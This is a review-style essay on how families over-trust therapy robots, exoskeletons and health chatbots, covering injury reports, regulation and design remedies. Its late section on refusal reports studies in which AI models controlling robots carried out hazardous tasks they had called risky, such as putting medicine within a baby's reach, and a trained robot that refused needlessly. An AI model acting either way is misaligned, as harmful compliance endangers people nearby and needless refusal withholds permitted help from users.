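*Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (2025) found that parents of children with rheumatic conditions were as likely to say they would use a chatbot for their child's health as for their own, so they may be no more cautious when the patient is their child. But the result concerns intentions, and parents could use a chatbot for both and still be far more careful with the answers about their child.

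None of these studies measured whether the advice was correct or whether parents followed incorrect advice. They show reliance on AI among people who had mostly chosen to use it already, but not how much of that reliance was mistaken.

### When a routine decision is dangerous

Parents and nurses try to keep machines away from serious decisions, but a decision can be both routine and serious. A family may give insulin to a child with diabetes several times a day. If a faulty reminder leads them to give a rapid-acting dose an hour before the intended meal, the child's blood sugar can fall dangerously low. With many other medicines, an hour makes hardly any difference. Reminders for insulin and for these other medicines sound the same, and after a few weeks the family is used to both.

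*Who Should I Believe?* warns that wrong recommendations from a health robot could be life-threatening, but it does not name the medicine in its scenario or give evidence of harm from a mistimed dose. Taking the medicine at four to settle the disagreement was harmless if it was a vitamin, but if it was insulin, the user should have checked first.

Whether to let a robot decide should therefore depend more on whether someone can still correct a mistake than on how often the decision comes up. A parent can stop an exoskeleton if a repetition looks painful, but she can't take back an injection. It makes sense to let a robot count repetitions while an adult watches, and to be much stricter about letting it choose a dose.

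Parents also have to decide that a matter is routine before they leave it to a machine. The mothers in the study by Savaş and colleagues asked ChatGPT about everyday feeding and meant to call a doctor about illness. But poor feeding in a young baby can be an early sign of illness, and a mother who treats it as a feeding question has already made the important judgement, which is whether the baby might be ill. Similarly, a parent who takes a child's complaints for ordinary reluctance to exercise will see no reason to question the robot's program.

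A family that cannot check everything can still check whenever something conflicts with the robot. The user who remembers five o'clock has a warning that the robot may be wrong, and so does the parent who sees a wince. If the family with three reminders a day opened the packet only when a reminder surprised them, and that happened once a month, they would spend twelve minutes a year checking instead of 18 hours.

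They would catch only the errors that surprise them, though, and an error will surprise them only if somebody still knows the schedule. After relying on the robot to keep track of it for a year, the user may have forgotten that the medicine was due at five.

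## Injuries from rehabilitation robots and the rules on supervision

No investigator appears to have traced an injury with an exoskeleton or gait trainer to over-trust, though some such injuries should eventually occur if adults trust therapy robots too much. Most of the recorded harm is sore or broken skin. The serious injuries are mainly fractures in adults with paralysis, who often have weak bones.

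That is only mildly reassuring, because the records rarely show who was watching, let alone what that person believed about the machine.

### Children in gait trainers

*Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which usually hold a patient in a harness and move the legs on a treadmill or footplates. The studies covered 985 people, most of them adults. Between 79 and 124 of them had a problem related to the training, and they reported more than 169 problems in all. The count includes minor problems, such as a pinching harness, as well as a broken shin.

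Only two of the 50 studies focused on children. One reported no problems. The other, by Borggraefe and colleagues, tested the Lokomat, a treadmill with robotic legs, and reported 47:

| Problem | Times reported | Severity | Children who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle pain | 16 | All mild | 0 |
| Joint pain | 14 | 12 mild, 2 moderate | 2 |
| Reddened skin | 12 | All mild | 0 |
| Broken skin | 4 | 2 mild, 1 moderate, 1 severe | 2 |
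| Tendon damage | 1 | Severe | 1 |

This study accounted for about a quarter of the problems in the review and two of the three severe ones. That may not mean children are more prone to injury, because Borggraefe's team gave patients a questionnaire, and people report more aches when asked about them. The Korean trial of a wearable robot reported no pain or skin damage among its children, and part of the difference may be how carefully each team looked for problems.

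Closer watching would have prevented few of the skin injuries, because the cuffs that strap the robot to the leg caused them and hid the skin underneath. Both obese children in the study developed skin problems, and in two cases the skin broke next to an area covered by a nappy. Checking the fit beforehand and the skin afterwards could help more than watching the child for an hour. Over-trust could still matter, because a parent who thinks the robot is harmless may skip those checks.

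An adult who notices a child grimacing from joint pain can stop the session before the pain gets worse. Shortening every session might not help, since Borggraefe's team found no link between these problems and how long or how far the children walked.

Simpler equipment also hurts people. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* reports 17 problems over 100 sessions with an exoskeleton and 31 over 100 sessions with unpowered leg braces. Most of the problems with each device were skin damage and pain. A family that chose braces over the robot for fear of sores might therefore see more of them.

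### Fractures without a fall

An exoskeleton's hinges have to line up with the wearer's joints. If they don't, the motors bend or twist the leg as well as turning the joint. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren et al., 2017) reports two fractures that misalignment may have caused.

A patient with a spinal cord injury broke both legs while using a Rex, an exoskeleton that balances itself. The patient finished the supervised session, noticed swollen ankles and knees that evening, and learned of the fractures the next day. The manufacturer suggested three contributing causes: the patient had osteoporosis, a spasm had knocked the heel stops out of place, and two ankle braces had restricted movement that the device needed. Another patient had a hairline fracture of an ankle bone after using a ReWalk exoskeleton. Neither patient could feel the injury,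 and both completed their sessions.

Having somebody in the room did not prevent the fracture in the Rex case. A therapist who knew what a displaced heel stop looked like might have prevented it, which is why He and colleagues point to poor training as a probable factor. Nothing in their account suggests that the therapist thought the Rex was infallible.

Bessler and colleagues' review describes a broken shin in an adult with partial paralysis. The patient had completed 18 Lokomat sessions and complained of pain at the front of the knee at the start of the nineteenth. A supervisor who takes such a complaint seriously can at least avoid making a fracture worse. But nobody had reported an unusual event in the earlier sessions, so it is unclear what closer supervision would have detected.

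*Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* describes a participant who broke both heel bones after only two introductory sessions and one training session, although an experienced physiotherapist had thoroughly screened every participant.

*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024) reports two heel fractures in a trial with 161 participants. Both occurred during early standing and stepping, without a fall, and X-rays suggested that the bones might already have been cracked. The researchers then began X-raying everyone's feet before letting them take part, and the device caused no more fractures. Two cases are too few to prove that the X-rays prevented further fractures, but X-raying was a more sensible remedy than telling companions to watch more closely.

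None of these reports identifies the patient as a child, but children who have hardly walked can also have fragile bones, so the problem may not be confined to adults. Most children with cerebral palsy can feel their legs, however, so an attentive adult may notice a child's pain from an injury that a paralysed patient would not feel.

### Falls

Supervision matters most for falls, but published studies report very few. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* covered 87 studies and found falls in only one, involving three patients.

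*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes apparently the same falls in more detail. Two participants fell a total of three times because of programming errors, and a third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. An overhead tether caught them every time. As He and colleagues point out, assistants might have given more support without the tether, so nobody can say how many of them would have reached the floor.

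These falls began with a fault in the equipment that would have existed however much people trusted it. A companion within reach could still have prevented an injury.

The companion also needs to know how the particular model fails. When He and colleagues wrote, a ReWalk that lost power would sink slowly into a sitting position, whether or not there was a chair behind the user. The Indego and the Ekso, two other exoskeletons, would instead lock the knees and leave the hips free, which helps someone standing still but could be dangerous mid-step.

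None of the cases in these reviews is a fall on stairs, which is the accident the father in the opening example risks. The best figures on stairs come from adults. Innolitics' *K221696 · Re Walk Robotics , Ltd* (2023), a consultancy's summary of an American regulatory file, reports that 47 European ReWalk users climbed 18,038 stairs over six years without a device-related injury. That is encouraging, but it amounts to only about 30 ordinary flights each and is not evidence of how safe an unsupervised seven-year-old would be.

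### Why the rates are uncertain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. For powered exoskeletons, the FDA's *TPLC*, a running record for each type of device, lists 17 reports from 2021 to 2025, with six in each of the last two years. Between six and nine of the 17 involved a fracture; the exact number is unclear because one report can carry more than one fracture code. One device tipped over. Two reports mention fire, and a person nearby could help in that situation.

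The record does not include the number of users, so the 17 reports cannot be turned into a rate. The recent increase may only mean that more people have exoskeletons. Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 30 days of learning about it, but they may never learn about a bruise that a family treats at home. The FDA puts the Lokomat in a different category, so its injuries would not be among the 17.

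Seven of the reports have a code meaning that nobody identified a problem with the device or its use. One has a code for an incorrect procedure and one for incorrect settings. None of the codes shows whether a companion was present. If a father left the room because he thought the exoskeleton could not fall, and his child was then injured, the report might record only a fracture.

Published studies have gaps as well. Only 36 of the 87 studies of wearable exoskeletons gave any information about harm. Bessler and colleagues included only studies that mentioned harm or its absence, but still rated the information in eight of their 50 as incomplete. Research teams also count problems differently. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* lists 81 problems in 242 sessions, but the assessors attributed only eight of them to the exoskeleton.

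That trial had no falls, but a short trial can easily miss a rare event. If the chance of a fall in each session is *p*, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no falls in *n* sessions is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. With 242 sessions, the true risk could be as high as one fall in about 80 sessions. At that rate, a child who trained every day might fall four or five times a year.

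Lifeward's *ReWalk Important Safety Information* states that fewer than 4% of ReWalk users have broken a limb. More recently, according to BriefGlance's *Lifeward's ReWalk Exoskeleton Shows Zero Fractures in German Users Since 2018*, the company reported no fractures among 97 German users and a fall in the worldwide rate from 3% to 0.3% between 2020 and 2025. By the same calculation as before, no fractures among 97 users is still compatible with a true rate of 3%. The worldwide decline would be better evidence, but it could be due to users who stopped reporting injuries or stopped walking in the device, rather than to improved screening.

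Children are almost absent from research on wearable exoskeletons. Of the 28 registered trials that He and colleagues examined, only three accepted anyone under 18, with minimum ages of 10, 12 and 15.

### What the American rules require

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) put powered leg exoskeletons in class II, the middle of three levels of control, and made them available only on prescription. They were still in class II in mid-2026. The order names nine risks, including falls, skin damage and user error. He and colleagues would add fractures not caused by a fall, and long-term effects.

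To sell such a device, a manufacturer must test it in the conditions where people will use it and consider how much supervision users need. It must provide training that teaches the clinician, user and companion to operate the device, use its safety features and recognise safe places to walk. The label must warn against dangerous activities and places and describe the supervision people had during testing, so a buyer can tell whether a good safety record depended on having a therapist beside the patient.

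The requirement that a companion be present comes from the clearance for each device, not from the order itself. The FDA cleared the ReWalk P6.0 for use at home and in the community "with supervision of a specially certified companion", and Innolitics' *K241822 · Rewalk Robotics Ltd. Dba Lifeward* (2025) gives the same condition for the newer ReWalk 7.

The ReWalk 7 may also go up and down stairs and kerbs, but the Innolitics summary for the Indego rules out both stairs and sports. A parent who has seen a video of one exoskeleton on a staircase could easily assume, wrongly, that another may be used there too.

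The order also sets no minimum age or height. These limits again depend on the device. AccessGUDID's *ReWalk 7 Personal Exoskeleton*, an official device record, gives a minimum age of 18, so an American parent who put a child in a ReWalk 7 would be using it outside its approved use, even with close supervision.

FDA ordered a study of falls after it let the first ReWalk onto the market in 2014. RAPS's *FDA warns wearable exoskeleton manufacturer* quotes the agency's concern that a fall could seriously injure or kill the user and could also hurt the person assisting. The manufacturer put off the agency's requests for more than a year and received a warning letter. It announced the start of the study in August 2016, over two years after the device's approval.

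### What happens when a companion is compulsory

Spungen and colleagues' trial shows how the companion rule works at home, though only for adults. Each veteran could train with up to three companions and had to pass an advanced skills test with them before taking the ReWalk home for four months.

Participants used the exoskeleton for an average of 86 minutes a week over about eight weeks, or roughly 11 hours in total. A child who trained for the two hours a day that Trexo Robotics allows would exceed that total in six days. Participants gave the lack of a companion as their reason for not using the exoskeleton in 177 of 403 recorded cases, far more often than illness or being busy.

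On those occasions, at least, people left the machine unused when no helper was free, rather than treating it as a substitute for one. They were keeping logs for researchers who contacted them every week, which may have made them more careful than an ordinary family would be after a year of use.

The rule's drawback is that someone who can't find a companion can't walk. Spungen and colleagues want safety features that would reduce or remove the need for a companion. Until designers achieve that, a parent whose child is begging to walk will be tempted to bend the rule.

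### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule them, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

This applies to a therapy robot only if the robot contains AI that is either a medical device in its own right or a safety component of one, and medical-device law requires an outside body to assess that device. A gait trainer that repeats a fixed walking pattern may not count as AI. A robot coach that estimates a child's fatigue and sets the length of the session is more likely to be covered, if its maker sells it as a medical device.

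As of late 2026, these duties do not yet bind manufacturers of medical devices. The 2024 text applies them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

The Act will also do less for families than for clinics. A clinic that uses a high-risk system must assign people with suitable competence, training and authority to oversee it. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a parent at home will have no such duty. The parent should still benefit from a better stop button or clearer warnings, since the maker's duties apply whether the robot is used in a clinic or at home.

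### From the clinic to the home

Clinics can control a session in ways that the law cannot at home. Borenstein and colleagues note that clinics can require a parent to stay, record how long a robot runs, and limit its use. Clinics also have more people to help. In one study that He and colleagues describe, stroke patients occasionally stumbled in a HAL exoskeleton, but an overhead tether and two therapists supported them when necessary. At home there may be no tether and only one parent, and a child may take the device out in the rain or into temperatures that affect how it performs.

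He and colleagues therefore warn that the low numbers of falls and fractures in clinical studies may understate the danger outside clinics. Keeping exoskeletons in clinics would avoid this problem, but Borenstein and colleagues accept that it could remove much of their benefit.

A robot may also lead other people to withdraw help. *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots* (Kapeller, Felzmann and colleagues, 2020) drew on three workshops, each with 20 to 30 participants from fields such as engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, who discussed which concerns mattered most. One significant worry was that a patient who moves about in a wearable robot will look more independent and seem to need less human care. Carers or hospitals might then cut back therapy with a person, or even replace human carers, although the patient's needs had not changed.

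The workshops collected concerns but did not measure how often this happens. Kapeller and colleagues also mention parents' over-trust, but they cite the exoskeleton survey by Borenstein and colleagues for it, so it is not separate evidence.

The worry about care is still plausible, and the veterans' trial shows why the mistake would be serious. Someone who gets around alone in a wheelchair needs a trained companion to walk in a ReWalk, so they depend more on help while walking. A child in an exoskeleton may also need an adult to put it on her, check her skin and stay within reach. If a school reassigned her aide after seeing her walk down the corridor, she would lose the person who made it safe for her to walk.

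## Designs and training meant to keep people attentive

Often only one adult in a family is available for a session, so several proposed remedies are meant to keep that adult attentive or make the robot safer when attention lapses. Borenstein and colleagues suggested most of them in 2017 and acknowledged that none would eliminate the risk.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies with families who use a children's therapy robot. Alarms are the only remedy with substantial evidence from children and caregivers, and that evidence comes from glucose monitors. The other evidence comes mostly from adults using software, moving through a simulated building or working with a robot dog.

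### Warnings and alarms

A child's exoskeleton could warn of danger with a flashing light, a spoken message or a vibration. The right choice depends partly on what the child can see, hear, feel and understand.

The survey of 78 clinicians asked what should happen if a child met a risky situation outside the clinic, such as trying to climb stairs unsupervised. About 72% would notify the parent first and 17% the child. They also chose the best way for the device to notify or protect the child:

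| Clinicians' preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Stop working | 36.4% |
| Sound a warning | 28.6% |
| Allow the response to be customised | 11.7% |
| Vibrate | 9.1% |
| Slow down | 5.2% |
| Combine several prompts | 5.2% |
| Show a visual warning | 0% |

Stopping was the most popular answer, although it is dangerous for a child who is already climbing. Few clinicians chose slowing down, which might give an adult time to reach her.

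A continuous glucose monitor tracks the sugar level of a child with diabetes through a sensor on the skin and sounds an alarm when the level is too high or too low. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review, describes an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted that they did not respond when alarms went off repeatedly. In another study, half of the people who had stopped using their monitor said the reason was too many alarms. Some users switched off the high-sugar alarms to avoid the interruptions.

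False alarms are a better explanation than indifference, because these families have strong reasons to take an alarm seriously. Even a fairly accurate device can produce many false alarms. Suppose a real danger arises in one exoskeleton session out of 100, and the alarm catches 95% of dangers but sounds in 5% of safe sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would give 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. A parent who learned from experience that about five in six alarms were false would respond more slowly to a real one.

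Alarms also bring relief. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases*, a review on rare disorders of sugar storage, found that monitors seem to ease caregivers' anxiety and improve sleep, although a child who lies on the sensor can set off a false alarm.

An alert sent to a parent's phone is hard to judge because a parent who feels relieved may go further away. In the earlier case, a parent looks in every ten minutes, so a distressed child waits five minutes on average. Suppose she gets an alert that detects 80% of distress and brings her back within a minute, and she then looks in only every half hour. The average wait falls to 3.8 minutes (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15). But the alert misses one distressed child in five, who waits 15 minutes on average, and possibly 30.

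The alert has helped most children but made things worse for the ones it misses. An alert to a parent in another room comes too late to prevent a fall, so remote alerts are easier to justify for a robot coach than for an exoskeleton.

### Locks, confirming presses and adjustable autonomy

Borenstein and his colleagues also suggested a robot that runs only while the main caregiver is nearby or has given permission. Such a lock could enforce rules like the Trexo Plus manual's requirement that the supervisor stay within three metres. With one, the father in the opening example could not have taken his call in the next room while the exoskeleton was running.

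A lock of this kind would detect where a tag or phone is, but not what its owner is doing. The device would still run if the tag were left on the sofa or if a father were reading his messages beside the child. It also needs a safe way to stop when the adult steps out of range, or the lock could cause a fall.

Alternatively, the robot could require someone to press a button at intervals. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends similar friction for AI software, such as an extra click that slows people down at critical decisions. An exoskeleton that required a press every two minutes would stop within two minutes of an adult walking away. But a parent would have to press the button 30 times an hour, and could soon do so without looking up. A button on the frame that the parent had to face the child to reach would be harder to press absent-mindedly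 than one on a tablet.

Frequent checks can also reduce the amount of therapy a child gets. Borenstein and colleagues warned that constant monitoring might make a device too burdensome to use at home. In the veterans' trial, the lack of a companion was already a common reason for not using the exoskeleton. A child who hardly walks without a machine could get very little walking if her parents can seldom meet the conditions for unlocking it.

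Adjustable autonomy is meant to reduce the burden of notices by letting parents choose to receive fewer once the robot seems reliable. But a long run without trouble also makes parents complacent, so they would receive fewer notices when they most needed them.

The run is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule used earlier for falls, 60 sessions without a failure are still compatible with a failure in one session in 20. If all 60 took place on a level floor, they are little evidence of how the robot would perform on a slope. A manufacturer could let parents turn off minor reminders but keep the lock near stairs, however well the robot has performed.

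### Making people think before they accept advice

A robot coach could ask a parent how tired her child looks before showing its own recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts people and makes them think before they accept a machine's answer. They have tested such designs on adults using software.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three designs meant to keep people attentive reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, compared with simply explaining the advice. The designs worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same designs also made people rely less on correct advice. If a robot is usually right, these designs could lead a family to make worse decisions.

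Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. In that study, three forcing designs all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 adults five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if one of the plan's steps changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

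People asked to examine the assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those asked to consider a changed step accepted them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, however, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with no questions. The article calls the two analyses consistent, but they conflict, so it gives little reason to put such questions in a therapy robot.

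The questions did not significantly raise participants' reported mental effort. Participants found the changed-step exercise more helpful, although it had the worst results. If parents behave similarly, a manufacturer that keeps the prompt its customers like best may keep a less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome.

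Asking the parent questions also takes time. A 20-second question every five minutes adds up to four minutes in an hour-long session. If she answers on a tablet, she spends those four minutes looking away from her child, so any question should at least require her to look at the child to answer it.

### Explanations

The evidence on robots that explain themselves is as worrying as it is encouraging. Explanations might make a robot easier to overrule, because a parent can see when its reasons are bad.

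The simulated evacuation in which explanations made people more likely to follow a robot also tested what the robot had to say. The robot first led each participant in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. When the emergency began, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. Nayyar and colleagues assigned about 60 people to each message and took the figure for no message from an earlier experiment:

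| What the robot told people | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| It asked them to follow | 22% |
| It asked, and said it was a robot | 25% |
| It asked, and said it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| It asked, and said it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The last message was the most persuasive, even though both exits were equally far away. This single sentence made people nearly four times as likely to follow the robot, although they had just watched it get lost. The increases for the two least informative messages could be due to chance.

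In a second experiment, a long explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and slowed the evacuation by 7.47 seconds. The researchers planned to repeat the work with physical robots but postponed this because of COVID-19.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make errors easy to spot. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If a robot coach tells a mother "her left knee is bending less than it did at the start", she can look at the knee to check, whereas a fatigue score of 0.3 gives her nothing to look at. In the medication study, people had nothing to check the explanation against, and it made no clear difference to what they did.

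### Less humanlike robots

Aroyo and colleagues consider it too simple to advise designers to leave out a robot's face and voice, even if these features encourage people to trust it too much. People may also over-trust a machine because they think machines are objective and never fail, and a more humanlike robot might remind them that it can make mistakes.

Findings are mixed on whether people obey robots more when they seem humanlike. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one study in which people complied more with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike, and several others in which human likeness made no significant difference.

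A robot's behaviour may matter more than its shape. For *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), Manor, Cohen and colleagues had 80 students search an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that helped to solve a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or mostly failed. With some students, the dog also followed them around, danced when they found something useful and hung its head when they did not, while with others it kept its distance and ignored them.

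The dog then recommended answers to nine puzzles, and five of those answers were wrong. The researchers had told the students that it was still learning and might make mistakes. Students whose dog had been incompetent but attentive followed its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had been competent. Those whose dog had been incompetent and aloof followed them less often, though the difference was barely significant.

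One student who had worked with an attentive but incompetent robot dog said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time." Aroyo and colleagues hoped for this reaction, since the student saw the robot as fallible. But students in that group still tended to accept the robot's wrong answers. People who know that a robot makes mistakes may forgive them instead of checking for them.

Warmth had a similar effect in software. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed with a chatbot's errors more often when it was warm, even though they had fact-checking tools and 87% used at least one during the experiment.

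Social robots are useful to autistic children partly because the children enjoy them, so making a therapy robot colder would make it less useful. Designers could perhaps keep the robot friendly towards the child and make its messages to the parent as plain as those of a blood-pressure monitor, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### Training in which the robot fails

Families could also see the device fail before they take it home. The researchers who surveyed the clinicians proposed letting parents, children and clinicians experience different failures under controlled conditions. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes a similar idea, "capability onboarding," in which people encounter a robot's limits in structured first sessions before they use it unsupervised. It also recommends showing what the robot does well, so that people who trust it too little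 can adjust.

A therapist might cut an exoskeleton's power while a harness holds the child wearing it, so that her father learns whether the device sinks or locks and where he has to stand. This would teach him how to respond to a power failure as well as what to believe about the device, and it would still be useful if over-trust turned out to be rare.

But the training may not change how closely a father watches. People in the mock evacuation followed a robot they had just seen fail, and trust in the bathing robot almost recovered while it was still making errors. A father who sees one failure in a clinic and then has three months without trouble may well become less watchful again, so he would probably need refresher sessions. A frightening demonstration could also permanently discourage a family from using a helpful device.

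Aroyo and colleagues ask whether users of some autonomous machines should have to pass a test, as drivers do. In a trial of the ReWalk exoskeleton, all the veterans who took one home had to pass a test, so the trial cannot show whether testing made anyone more careful.

### Robots that refuse unsafe tasks

A robot that refuses to do something dangerous protects a child even when nobody is watching. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when going is unsafe. It argues that the person who gave the command should be able to override the refusal.

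Deciding who can override a robot's refusal is difficult when the user is a child. If a teenager can override her exoskeleton's refusal to climb, the refusal will not stop her, but if only her father can, she cannot climb whenever he is wrong or out of reach. Borenstein and colleagues regard refusal as perhaps the most extreme remedy, partly because it raises the question of how free a young patient should be to take risks.

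Refusing too often is also a problem, because a family might switch such a robot off. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared several strategies in a simulation. A robot that always obeyed had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule against risky commands cut this to 25.8%, with about 11 refusals per episode, of which 91% were justified and roughly one was needless. A trained robot cut the rate to 0.5% but refused about 19 times per episode, and only 78% of those refusals were justified, leaving roughly four needless ones.

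General-purpose AI models now control robots, and so far they are poor at refusing unsafe tasks. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), Sun, Leet and colleagues gave seven leading models five such tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot. Trials with a physical robot had similar results.

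*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in 91 simulated household scenes where the only safe choice was to refuse. When asked, ten of the twelve called more than 87% of the instructions risky. When they controlled the robot, the twelve models together refused in 27.3% of attempts and caused harm in 37.4%. They did worst with poisoning hazards, such as putting medicine within a baby's reach, where they refused in 6.7% of attempts and caused harm in 61.1%. Across all hazards, reminding the models that the people and animals in the scene were living beings raised refusals to 36.6% and reduced harm to 30.4%.

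These results suggest that people could over-trust a robot in a new way. A mother might ask it whether an action is dangerous, get a sensible answer, and assume that the robot would never take that action.

Training can make robots much better at refusing hazardous tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) describes tests of a real robot arm on five kinds of task, including handing something to a baby. Adding examples of refusal to the robot's training cut the share of hazardous tasks it completed from 39.6% to 0.4%, and it completed safe tasks about as often as before.

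Therapy is also difficult because an exercise that is safe at the first repetition may be harmful at the twelfth. The models in these tests seldom refused partway through a task. Sun and colleagues counted only 12 mid-task refusals out of 214, and Chang and colleagues found that 88% of safe refusals came before the arm had moved. A robot coach would have to keep checking the child throughout the session.

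A simpler safeguard may be enough for an exoskeleton. If a sensor can detect the edge of a stair, the device could stop walking, much as the baby walker mentioned earlier stops at a step. The sensor would have to be very dependable, since parents would soon rely on it.

### Deliberate failures

One unusual proposal is to have a robot occasionally fail on purpose so that people keep watching it. The flight simulation experiment provides some support for this, since people noticed more malfunctions when the automation's reliability varied.

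Borenstein and colleagues use the example of a child who wants to climb a ladder in an exoskeleton. If the device stops working before she starts, she will be frustrated but may be spared a fall from a great height, whereas a stop once she is on the ladder would almost certainly injure her. A robot that fails deliberately must therefore be able to detect when failing is safe, and a robot that can recognise a ladder could instead be programmed not to climb it.

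Even a well-timed deliberate failure can do harm, and the earlier formula can be used to calculate how much more closely people would have to watch to offset it. In the invented example, a robotic device created a hazard in 1% of sessions and relaxed parents caught 85% of them, for a risk of 0.0015. Suppose the device now fails deliberately in one session out of ten, and one such failure in twenty creates a real hazard. These failures add 0.005 to the probability of a hazard, raising it to 0.015. The parents must then catch 90% of hazards to bring the risk back to 0.0015 (0.015 × 0.10).

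If the failures are harmless, any improvement in people's attention is a gain. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a similar method for AI software, in which investigators plant an error in the output and see whether the user notices. It acknowledges that unannounced drills give a more realistic picture, while safer arrangements may not show how people actually behave. A drill for a robot coach could be an obvious miscount of repetitions, but one for an exoskeleton should probably not involve the legs.

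Parents would have to be told about the drills, if only because a company that secretly makes a child's medical device malfunction would deserve to lose their trust. But parents who know about the drills may mistake a real fault for one. The robot could avoid this by announcing each drill as soon as it ends, so that parents treat any fault without an announcement as real.
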